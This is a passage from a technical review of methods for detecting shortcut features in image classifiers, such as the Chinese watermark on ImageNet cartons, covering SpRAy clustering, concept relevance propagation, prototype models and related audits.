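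The groups are also small. If ten of the top 20 classes had artefacts and τ did not predict which ones, the AUC would still exceed 0.63 about one time in six. If only three of the 63 random classes had artefacts, chance would typically move the AUC by about 0.17 in either direction, so a result near 0.5 would not rule out a moderate effect.

Anders and colleagues stress that a low τ does not show that a class is free of artefacts. The bottom 20 must have included at least one class with an artefact, because the AUC is undefined unless a group contains classes both with and without artefacts.

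The researchers decided for themselves which classes had artefacts, based on ImageNet's description of each class and their "subjective human understanding" of the images. Some judgement is unavoidable, but if the people judging knew a class's rank, or looked mainly at its clusters, they were more likely to find artefacts where τ was high. They also included candidate artefacts, so a class could count as having one before anyone had tested whether the network used it.

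Anders and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by planting the artefact themselves. For each of the ten digits, they gave 20% of that digit's images a distinctive colour, left all other images white and trained a small network. They then split that digit's maps into two clusters and computed τ for the split. To measure separately how much the network relied on the colour, they recorded its accuracy when every test image was coloured.

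The digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9 had a high τ. For all of these except 1, accuracy fell below 30% on the coloured images, compared with 98% to 99% on ordinary ones, so the network had clearly learned the shortcut. The colour caused comparatively little confusion with 1. The network also often mistook coloured digits for an 8, even though τ for 8 was close to zero. A high τ was therefore usually a sign of a real shortcut, but τ could also be low when there was one. Photographs vary much more than digits, so τ may well do worse on them.

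### What the clusters contained

Anders and colleagues then opened clusters that lay far from the other maps of their class. Several had an obvious common feature:

| Class | What the images in a cluster share |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A yellow watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and often a second watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right |
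| Laptop | A rendered laptop seen from one angle, with a different pattern on the lid each time |
| Stethoscope | Padding at the top and bottom |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | In one cluster, four rounded corners; in another, a wooden mannequin head |
| Jigsaw puzzle | One of at least three identical cutting patterns, apparently pasted onto the picture digitally |

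The padding in the stethoscope images resembles the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs, but it is part of the stored images, so changing how the network's inputs are resized would not remove it.

Some of these features are also less clearly illegitimate than others. Watermarks have nothing to do with garbage trucks, nor rounded corners with shawls. But a cutting pattern is what makes a picture look like a jigsaw puzzle, and Anders and colleagues note that it is the only feature that identifies the class in many of the affected images. The problem is that the same few patterns recur exactly, so the network can memorise the position of particular lines without learning what puzzle pieces look like in general. The laptop cluster is similar, because its rendered images do show laptops. Near-duplicates raise τ whether or not they are harmful.

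The puzzle patterns also appear in ImageNet's validation images, which researchers normally use for testing. A network therefore gets credit for memorising the patterns, just as the fox classifier got credit for recognising the logo. Anders and colleagues found the overlap by clustering the class's training and validation images together.

Other artefacts appear in more than one class. Grey borders like those on the mountain bikes also appear on some images of espresso makers and guillotines, and the Latin watermark appears on more than cartons. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) both describe these marks. The second paper explains that the text at the bottom right of carton images is often a domain name or a timestamp, and credits the SpRAy analysis with showing that several ImageNet classes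 contain images with Chinese watermarks.

A cluster with an obvious common feature doesn't necessarily reveal a problem. The most separate cluster for swimming trunks was harmless when the researchers clustered maps from an inner layer. When they pasted artefacts from several such clusters into images of other classes, some had a large effect on the network's answers and others hardly any.

### A second discovery of the carton watermark

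The best independent evidence is for the carton watermark. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, present the Chinese watermark as their own discovery and do not cite the SpRAy work. Their Grad-CAM maps for a different network, ResNet-50, highlighted the characters in the middle of the training images. The text names carton factories or their contact people, so it probably comes from pictures that businesses put on the web.

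None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation images overall. In this case the low score on the ordinary test was a hint, although a class can also score badly just because it is difficult.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent Chinese watermark across the centre of every image. The text repeats the word for "shortcut". They compared each network's accuracy on the two sets, both for all 1,000 classes and for cartons alone:

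| Network | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned web images | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B (captioned web images) | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |
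| Average of all networks tested | | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The change for cartons is the more convincing evidence. A watermark across the middle of a picture could lower accuracy by covering part of the object, but that would not make cartons easier to recognise. With the watermark added, ResNet-50 recognised 44 of the 50 carton images in the validation set, up from 24.

Across all classes, ResNet-50's probability for "carton" rose by an average of 7.6 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points. False "carton" answers therefore probably caused less than half of the drop. The rest could come from the characters covering objects or shifting predictions towards other classes.

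Better networks lose less accuracy overall, but they may still use the shortcut. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images before it learns the labels, lost only 3.5 points across all classes but still gained 30 on cartons. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions and has no special training on ImageNet's labels, yet it gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, one of the huge web collections used to train CLIP models, and suggest this as an explanation. Their finding supports Geirhos and colleagues' point that collecting more images does not reliably remove a shortcut, especially when the new images come from the same kinds of website.

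The Chinese characters also affect classes other than cartons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of seven common characters to 998 ImageNet pictures, at a random position in each, and measured how reliably each class's score separated the marked pictures from the originals. They tested 20 trained networks and four kinds of text: Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. Müller had also worked on the SpRAy study of ImageNet, so this evidence is not fully independent.

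Chinese characters gave by far the clearest separation, and the classes they affected included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with Chinese text. Other kinds of text had the most effect on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is a reasonable clue. Bykov and colleagues see this contrast as evidence that the reaction to Chinese characters is Clever Hans behaviour.

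In GoogLeNet, the worst affected network, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. This count includes classes whose score consistently fell when the characters were present, and a consistent change can be too small to alter the network's answer. Still, the count suggests that inspecting one suspicious cluster in one class can greatly understate how many classes an artefact affects. A class's score may fall when the characters are present even if none of its training images are watermarked, and clustering those images cannot then reveal the effect.

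### Bird feeders, graffiti and other shortcuts

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes without clustering heatmaps. They took the activations just below the network's output and weighted each by its contribution to the class score. For each class, they then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these contributions vary across its training images. A direction may correspond to a feature that only some of the images contain.

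They then visualized each direction by changing a plain grey image to increase the contribution along that direction. This requires a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. If the resulting image for "hummingbird" shows a bird feeder but no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

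For each class, a person looked at ten directions, each shown with its synthetic image, the five training images with the highest values, and Grad-CAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained, including bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and jets of water for "fireboat".

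These are mostly real objects that appear in different places, whereas SpRAy's reported finds are mainly near-duplicates and marks in a fixed position. The two methods seem to complement each other. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would scatter those that highlight bird feeders across clusters, and a person looking for objects other than the labelled one might not notice a slightly rounded corner.

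The 13 hours also suggest that a ranking is not always needed, because a person who can judge a class from a single page of pictures in under a minute can feasibly screen all 1,000 classes. A ranking saves more time with SpRAy, whose clusters take longer to judge because someone has to choose a clustering, select groups and compare images. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the SpRAy pipeline as complex and its analysis as limited to a few features in a subset of 100 classes. The second point is slightly unfair because τ ranks all 1,000 classes, although people judged only 103 of them to check the ranking.

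The high number of affected classes is also a reason to doubt the labels in that check. If 23% of classes have a harmful shortcut, about 15 of 63 random classes and about five of the bottom 20 should have one, yet the SpRAy researchers found candidates only occasionally. They may have been looking for a narrower kind of feature, and the networks were different, but they probably also missed some shortcuts, which would make the AUC values less reliable in all three groups.

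Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs that show the feature but not the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photographs for each to form a test set called Spurious ImageNet. For the hummingbird class, they compute the probability that a network assigns the label "hummingbird" with more confidence to a photograph of the bird than to one of an empty feeder. A network's score is the average of this probability over all the classes in the test set, and it should be close to 1 if the network ignores the features.

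ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection where bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own labels, scored 0.910. Labeling the distracting object evidently helps but does not solve the problem. The photographs were deliberately chosen to be hard, as each had already misled at least two of four networks. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

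### Tests on more recent models

Researchers still use the carton watermark as a test. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) changes how vision transformers direct attention to parts of an image, and compares the modified networks with standard ones on ImageNet-W. The modified networks did better both across all classes and on cartons alone. The standard transformers must therefore still have relied on the watermark, which is unsurprising because they learn from the same ImageNet pictures.

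*SwordBench* (2026) uses a different kind of watermark, pairing ImageNet classes with specific pieces of text. On the pairs chosen for their strong effect, CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, lost accuracy, but DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did not. The researchers suspect that training on captions teaches a network to use written hints. The carton problem is somewhat different because random characters have an effect too, so DINOv2's result does not show that it would be unaffected by a watermark common in one class of its training images.

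Models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns in realistic images and found that even the best often relied on such patterns. *SpurLens* (2025) used the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. For each class, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate 32 possible cues, then measured how much more often a model recognised the object when a cue was present. For the American alligator, the largest gap was 17.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 21.3 for LLaVA 1.6, with water as the cue in both cases. For the tench, a freshwater fish, it was 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with reeds as the cue, and 18.0 for LLaVA 1.6, with a fishing rod.

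The smaller of these gaps are weak evidence. Each gap is the largest of 32 differences between sets of 50 images, and noise alone will often make the largest difference several points, even for a model that ignores every cue. The larger gaps are harder to explain by chance, and water is a plausible cue for an alligator. But recognising an alligator less often on dry land is a milder fault than reporting one in an empty pond. *SpurLens* measures the second fault separately, with images from the other 99 classes.

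## Clustering inner layers, concepts or activations instead of pixel maps

Anders and colleagues compared ImageNet heatmaps pixel by pixel, which favours artefacts that appear in a fixed place in the picture. To group features whose position varies, such as bird feeders, one can cluster relevance scores from a layer inside the network, where each score belongs to a feature, such as fur or lettering, as well as to a position.

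### What an inner layer adds

A convolutional layer consists of *channels*. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern and produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image the pattern occurs. The LRP backward pass that produces a pixel map also gives a relevance score for each channel at each position, with no extra computation.

To remove the position, the user can add up each channel's relevance over its grid or keep only the largest value (max-pooling). Each image then has one number per channel. Suppose the fox classifier has a layer with three channels, which respond to fur, pointed ears and lettering, and the agency's logo can appear in any corner:

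| Photograph | Fur | Ears | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox on the left, no logo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fox on the right, no logo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Logo in the bottom left corner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Logo in the top right corner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The pixel maps of these four photographs could all be about equally far apart, because their relevance falls in different cells. Their channel scores, however, form two pairs of identical rows.

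Channel scores also help when an artefact overlaps the object. In the carton images, Chinese characters lie across the carton, so a pixel map can be bright in the same place whether the network relied on the characters or on the cardboard. Separate channels for lettering and cardboard would distinguish the two. Channel scores can also help with a colour cast. Its relevance may be spread thinly over the whole pixel map, but a channel that responds to that colour can still score highly.

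Pooling discards location, which is sometimes the only thing that makes a feature suspicious. The padded borders of the aeroplane photographs looked much like smooth sky, so a channel for smooth blue areas would probably respond similarly to both. Anders and colleagues kept each channel's full grid when they clustered inner layers, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. Their clusters therefore still depend on position, but less in deeper layers, where the grids are coarser. In VGG-16, the grid shrinks from 224 by 224 positions at the input to 14 by 14 in the last convolutional layers.

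### Three ImageNet classes at different depths

To see which depth works best, Anders and colleagues calculated the separability score τ at the input of VGG-16 and at several layers inside it, numbered up to 10. At each depth, they averaged the scores over different numbers of clusters, from 2 to 32. "Laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input, while "swimming trunks" separated best at layer 4.

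They then left out one cluster at a time and recalculated τ to find which clusters were responsible, using the version with 32 clusters at each class's best layer. The cluster whose removal lowered τ the most had contributed the most to the separation. For "laptop" this was the group of near-identical rendered laptops, and for "mountain bike" it was the group with a grey border and a watermark.

For "swimming trunks", the top cluster contained fairly similar pictures of swimming trunks with no visible artefact, and the second cluster also looked harmless. The third contained male upper bodies. Anders and colleagues count this as Clever Hans behaviour, because a bare chest often appears with swimming trunks but the classifier should not use it to identify them.

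A person who opened only the most separate cluster would have missed the upper bodies, but their cluster ranked third out of 32, so opening a handful would have been enough. Finding the right layer is harder, since the class name "swimming trunks" gives no reason to look at layer 4.

Anders and colleagues suggest that more complex artefacts separate best in deeper layers. This is plausible, because a grey border always covers the same pixels, while a torso covers different pixels from image to image. But they illustrate it with only three classes, and they judge each artefact's complexity by impression. It seems sensible to cluster at the input and at two or three inner layers, although this gives several times as many clusters to look through.

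### Input maps and inner layers compared on one network

Pahde and colleagues compared SpRAy at the input with SpRAy at an inner layer of the same network, a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma (a skin cancer) in photographs of skin. Some of the photographs contained rulers or other traces of the examination. The researchers had also added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images. They applied SpRAy only to melanoma images so that the clusters would not simply reflect the diagnosis.

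The input version used cosine distance to compare LRP maps. The inner version took the relevance after the third of the network's four main blocks and max-pooled each channel.

The images with black circles formed a group in both versions, but those with rulers did so only at the inner layer. Pahde and colleagues marked the same ruler images in the plot of the input maps and found them scattered throughout. They conclude that the ruler is too complex to detect at the input. A simpler explanation may be that rulers lie along different edges and at different angles, while the circle is always in the same place.

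This is the most direct evidence that clustering inner layers can reveal something that clustering pixel maps misses, since the comparison used the same network and images. But the researchers judged the groups by eye from two-dimensional plots and do not report what share of the ruler images the inner-layer group contained. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), an earlier framework from the same line of research, also clusters inner-layer relevance and uses the clusters to label images that contain an artefact.

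SpRAy groups images, but Pahde and colleagues also tried grouping channels that the network uses on the same images. A channel far from the others may respond to an artefact. They found channels that respond to rulers and to a bluish tint. Another method, DORA, compares channels by how strongly they respond to synthetic images that excite the other channels. It found channels that respond to rulers and to white hair.

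Neither approach was better in every case. The researchers brightened chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, so that brightness predicted the diagnosis. This was hard to see among the channels but easy to find by grouping the images. Both approaches can struggle with an artefact that is too common to stand out. For example, a planted timestamp and planted noise in heart recordings became so important to their networks that the channels for them did not clearly look like outliers.

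### Following the relevance of one channel

Channels in a real network have only numbers, unlike the named channels in the fox example, so someone who finds a cluster of images with high relevance in channel 361 still has to work out what that channel responds to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced *concept relevance propagation* (CRP) for this. CRP treats each channel as a concept that a person may be able to recognise, and shows where in an image that concept contributed to the decision.

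CRP works like LRP, except that at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

Rᵢ(c) = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) δⱼ꜀ Rⱼ

zᵢⱼ is again the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. The new term δⱼ꜀ is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen channel c and 0 otherwise.

The small network used to explain LRP shows the effect. Its inputs were 3 and 1, and its two hidden units received relevances of 4 and 2.

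| Relevance passed on | Input x1 | Input x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit only | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second hidden unit only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The two conditional maps add up to the ordinary map, so CRP splits one heatmap into a separate heatmap for each channel. The values in each map add up to its channel's contribution to the score. Adding up each map's values within one region, such as a corner with a logo, shows which channels mattered there.

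To find out what a channel stands for, Achtibat and colleagues use *relevance maximisation*. They sort the images in a dataset by the channel's relevance and show the top few, cropped to the parts that the channel's heatmap highlights. A person then names the channel based on these pictures, such as "fur" or "red spot". The older approach, activation maximisation, sorts the images by how strongly the channel responds, whether or not the response affects the decision.

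They applied this to an ImageNet picture of a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Sorting by activation suggested that the most relevant channels in this band responded to white strokes. Sorting by relevance showed more specifically that the network used them for strokes in written characters. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another. The network still recognised the safe without them, although the watermark had helped it to do so.

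They also searched for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was highly relevant. The classes "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener" all had images with similar watermarks. Many of these marks were faint enough to miss when looking at the picture. This search across classes is a useful addition to SpRAy, which clusters one class at a time.

Channel 361 was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are reasonable features for a classifier to use. A channel can therefore contribute to a shortcut for one class and to a sound decision for another. Grouping images by channel scores can also be misleading, because the classifier may have reached its decisions differently for two images with the same score for channel 361.

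Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people. They trained two networks, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. Participants recruited online saw explanations from one method and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction. There were 25 people for each of five methods, and guessing would give 50% in both columns:

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
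|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was the most useful for this task, although participants rated it the least clear. People who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did barely better than chance. However, all participants knew that the border was the suspected artefact, so the study shows only that CRP helps people judge a suspicion they already have. An auditor using SpRAy usually starts without one.

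### Prototypes of how a class is recognised

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, combined channel relevances with a different way of grouping. Their method, *prototypical concept-based explanations* (PCX), has much the same purpose as inner-layer SpRAy but replaces the similarity graph with a statistical model. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Compute the relevance of every channel in one layer for each training image. This gives each image a list of numbers, ν.
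2. Fit a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the lists as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds.
3. Take the centre of each cloud as a *prototype*, and show the training image closest to it.
4. Compare new images with the prototypes.

The mixture model gives the probability density of a list ν as

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

where λᵢ is the share of images in cloud i and μᵢ is its centre. Cᵢ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each channel's relevance varies and which channels vary together. N is the usual bell-curve formula for several dimensions.

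For a new image, a low value of log p(ν) means the network reached its decision in an unusual way. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts it used more or less than in prototype i. In one example, a network recognising a flamingo relied more on water and less on the colour red than was typical. SpRAy as described so far has no step for assigning a new image to an existing group, so PCX is better suited to checking a classifier while it is in use.

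Dreyer and colleagues applied PCX to ImageNet and again found the Chinese watermark on cartons, this time as the most characteristic concept of the "carton" prototype. Someone who looked only for unusual decisions would have missed it, because the watermark was part of the model's usual decision for cartons. They therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers, just as it is worth inspecting the largest cluster in SpRAy.

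One group of outliers showed tiger cats sitting in cartons, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves and lynxes behind fences. Some revealed labelling mistakes, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages. These objects can appear almost anywhere in a picture, so PCX seems to find some patterns that pixel-based SpRAy misses.

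The results depend on how many prototypes the user asks for. The cats in cartons got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number. With more prototypes, the model describes the images better, but the prototypes change more when the researchers refit them to different subsets of the data. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing this number automatically to future work.

Rare artefacts are also a problem, because covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images from which to estimate them, and an artefact that appears in 20 of those images would hardly provide enough data to fit a separate cluster.

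### Why not cluster the activations?

Inner-layer activations are easier to obtain than relevances because they don't require a backward pass or a choice of propagation rule. But they only show which features are present in an image, and a network can detect a feature without using it for the class in question.

Achtibat and colleagues describe four channels that respond to buttons and keys. All four were active on pictures of laptops and of remote controls, so activations alone would make the two kinds of decision look similar, but their relevances differed greatly. Two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did nearly the reverse. The fourth had little relevance for either class and mattered mostly for "typewriter keyboard".

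Dreyer and colleagues measured the difference with groups of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat. They computed one prototype per class and assigned new images to the most likely prototype. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The percentages below are averages over several layers of each network:

| Scores used | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
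| LRP, epsilon rule | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| LRP, mixture of rules | 42.3 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| Highest activation per channel | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| Mean activation per channel | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |

Relevances did much better, but the task may favour them. A relevance score explains the output for one class, so it already carries some information about that class. An auditor also needs to tell apart two ways of recognising a carton, which is different from telling a lynx from a tiger. In a test closer to that need, the researchers removed the concepts that mattered most to the nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Relevances had only a small advantage in that test. The activation prototypes were also slightly more stable.

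The mixture of LRP rules did worse than the plain epsilon rule in all three networks, although people often recommend such mixtures for pixel maps. A likely reason is that mixtures suppress noise by favouring positive contributions, which can make the maps of different classes more alike. Pooling already removes much of the noise, so the mixture loses class information for little benefit. Someone who moves from pixel maps to inner layers should probably also change the rules.

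Anders and colleagues tested activations on an artefact they had planted in CIFAR-10. They made two versions of the training data, both with a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels:

- In the Clever Hans version, the patch was on 25% of the aeroplane images.
- In the backdoor version, the patch was on 10% of all images, and the researchers changed the label of each of these images to "aeroplane".

A *backdoor* is a trigger that an attacker plants so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Anders and colleagues trained a small network on each version, then used a method designed to detect backdoors. For each image labelled "aeroplane", it computes the outlier score

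sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

where aᵢ is the image's list of activations, ā is the average list, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. An image gets a high score if it is far from the average in that direction.

The scores identified the patched images perfectly in the backdoor version, with an AUC of 1.0. In the Clever Hans version the AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. The researchers explain that the patch is the only thing linking a relabelled frog to "aeroplane", so the network has to respond to it strongly. A patched image of a real aeroplane also shows wings and sky, so the network can recognise it without the patch.

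The relabelling is another reason for the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so when a tenth of the whole collection is relabelled "aeroplane", nearly half of the images with that label show something else. The main direction of variation would then separate aeroplanes from frogs and trucks even if the network ignored the patch. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds the odd images rather than the artefact itself.

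The experiment shows that an outlier test that works on backdoors can fail completely on an ordinary shortcut. It is weaker evidence for using relevances instead, because it did not include SpRAy. The simple network, which classified 49.1% of ordinary test images correctly, may also have made little use of the patch. In the similar check of the Zennit and CoRelAy software, which used a 2-by-2 square, relevance maps formed clearer clusters in only some of the tasks.

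Relevance and activation methods also overlap. The weighted activations that Neuhaus and colleagues used to find the bird feeders are already a simple form of attribution.

### Grouping by rank

Other researchers have kept the idea of grouping attributions but changed how they measure similarity. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed *global attribution mapping* (GAM) in the same year as SpRAy. It treats each attribution as a ranking of features by importance. The method drops the signs, scales each attribution so that its values add up to one, and measures how much two rankings disagree. For every pair of features that the rankings put in opposite order, one version of the distance adds

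wᵢwⱼ, with wᵢ = πᵢσᵢ

where πᵢ and σᵢ are the importance of feature i in the two attributions.

GAM then groups the attributions with *k-medoids*. This resembles k-means, but the centre of each group is an actual attribution, the one with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. Each centre is therefore the explanation of a real decision, and the size of its group shows how many decisions it represents.

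Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data where feature A decided half of the cases and feature B decided the rest. Of 2,000 test cases, GAM put 953 in a group with 93% of the importance on A, and 1,047 in a group with 95% on B. When A decided three quarters of the cases, the groups contained 72% and 28% of the cases. On a mushroom dataset, the three groups were much less distinct, sharing on average eight of their ten most important features.

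GAM is designed for data whose features have a fixed meaning, like the smell of a mushroom, and not for pixels. It would be a poor choice for heatmaps because it weights each feature by the product of its importances in the two attributions, so a feature counts only if it matters in both. If one heatmap has all its relevance on a logo and another has all of it on a fox, every product is zero, and so is the distance between the maps. With two features, the distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is about 0.003, while the distance between the much more similar (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) is about 0.06. Channel relevances have a more fixed meaning than pixels, but they would have the same problem.

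### Looking for groups with many errors

*Slice discovery* methods such as Domino start instead from the classifier's mistakes, looking for groups of similar images on which it does badly. They need no heatmaps, and they focus on images where the model's behaviour causes harm.

However, the classifier usually gets images with a shortcut right. In the fox example, its mistakes are the 20 or so test foxes without a logo. A slice discovery method might group these, but a person looking at them would see ordinary foxes and have to notice that something was missing. If every fox in the test set had a logo, there might be no such group. SpRAy can group the correct answers by how the classifier reached them, so the two approaches fail in different situations.

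Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, combine heatmaps with error rates. They object that SpRAy shows recurring patterns without saying which parts of a pattern belong to a shortcut. To separate the two, they compare three networks:

- the network under investigation
- a network trained for the same task on data where the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, does not predict the label
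- a network trained to recognise the suspected attribute

For each image, they compute a heatmap from every network and rank the regions of each map. They measure how closely the ranking from the network under investigation matches that of the attribute network, after removing what the balanced network's ranking accounts for. A close match suggests that the network under investigation uses regions where the attribute is visible. They also do the reverse to find regions that belong to the proper task, and group the images by both results.

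The grouping uses either k-means or *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which lets one image belong partly to several patterns. Achara and colleagues used half of their test images to estimate how often the network made mistakes in each pattern, then ranked the other half by expected risk. With matrix factorisation, the riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of all the mistakes, depending on the dataset and network, whereas 20% would be expected from picking images at random. Matrix factorisation did better than k-means in all ten combinations of dataset and network.

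This makes the groups useful for deciding which images to check, but it is not strong evidence that they describe shortcuts. The researchers normally keep only the regions that support a match between the networks. When they instead used only the regions that count against a match, they found more of the mistakes in seven of the ten combinations. The risk scores must therefore depend on something broader than agreement about where the shortcut is. Networks trained in the same way also shared only 26% to 53% of their riskiest images, compared with about 20% for two random selections.

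The method's main limitation compared with SpRAy is that someone has to name the attribute first and label enough images to train the other two networks. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to propose attributes. SpRAy could also propose them, and their method could then show how a known shortcut varies between groups of images.

### Naming shortcuts automatically

Several recent methods try to make clusters easier to interpret by finding features that are easier to name. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies *sparse autoencoders* to image encoders such as CLIP and measures how often each visual concept appears in a dataset. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. These features tend to have clearer meanings than single channels.

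*ConceptScope* can show that logos are common among the foxes and absent among the badgers. It examines the data, not a classifier, so by itself it does not establish whether a particular classifier uses the logo. *ConceptScope* argues that methods based on a model's behaviour cannot identify the training images responsible for a bias. This criticism is fair for methods that study test errors, but not for SpRAy run on the training images, because each cluster is then a list of training images.

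*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) examines the classifier itself. It splits the network's inner representation into concepts without labels for the shortcut, then checks how each concept would change if training took one more step to correct a mistake. If the fox classifier misses a fox with no logo, the correction would tend to increase the lettering concept. If it mistakes a badger with a logo for a fox, the correction would tend to reduce it. The changes are less uneven for concepts that properly belong to the class. The method ranks suspicious concepts, which SpRAy does not, but it seems to need some images that break the usual pattern.

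Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, also search a network's inner representation for shortcuts without using shortcut labels. They then immediately retrain the network so that its answers no longer depend on what they find. This saves a person the work of studying clusters, but it also means that no person decides whether a feature is a shortcut.

Language models can suggest names directly. *SpurLens* asks GPT-4 for possible misleading cues, then uses an object detector to find images with and without each cue. The detector agreed with people about 92.5% of the time on one set of photographs and 89.4% on ImageNet. For 20 random pairs of an object and a cue, the measured effect of the cue was almost the same whether people or the detector sorted the images (a correlation of 0.988). The measurement therefore seems reliable for cues on the list. However, a language model is unlikely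 to suggest rounded corners for a shawl or a yellow watermark for a garbage truck, though it can easily suggest water for an alligator.

Delzer and Bender wrote in 2026 that they knew of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for labelling which images contain a shortcut, except doing it by hand. That may be slightly too strong, since PCX also assigns every image to a group. But PCX is a close relative of SpRAy that clusters the same kind of relevance scores, and a person still has to look at its prototypes and decide which are a problem.

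## Testing whether a cluster is a shortcut, and removing it

A cluster of relevance maps provides only a hypothesis about what the classifier relies on. If 40 fox photographs form a group and all of them have the agency's logo, the classifier may rely on the logo. It may instead rely on something else those photographs share, such as the agency's lighting, or the maps may highlight the logo because it is conspicuous, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks. To find out, a developer identifies the common feature, adds it to other images or removes it from those that have it, and measures how the classifier's output changes. If the feature is a shortcut, the cluster can also help to correct the classifier.

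### Adding the feature to other images

Adding a feature is usually easier than removing it. An opaque watermark hides the pixels underneath, and whatever the developer puts in their place may affect the classifier too. Anders and colleagues cut a watermark out of an affected image and blend it into others with

h(x) = (1 − a)x + az

where x is a pixel of the new image, z is the matching pixel of the watermark, and a is the watermark's opacity, from 0 to 1. A half-transparent white watermark (z = 1, a = 0.5) turns a dark pixel of 0.2 into 0.6. The classifier's sensitivity to the watermark is then the average size of the change in its output over images that did not have the watermark before.

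Pasting the logo onto badgers tests whether it can mislead the classifier, while removing it from foxes tests whether the classifier needs it. A classifier that has learned both the logo and the animal may recognise every fox without its logo but mistake a badger with a logo for a fox. With the horse tag, the classifier's answer changed both when researchers cut the tag out of some photographs and when they pasted it into another.

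The developer can also paste a different logo of the same size into the same corner. If the "fox" score rises just as much, the classifier responds to any lettering there, and the developer has named the feature too narrowly.

### Artefacts pasted into ImageNet photographs

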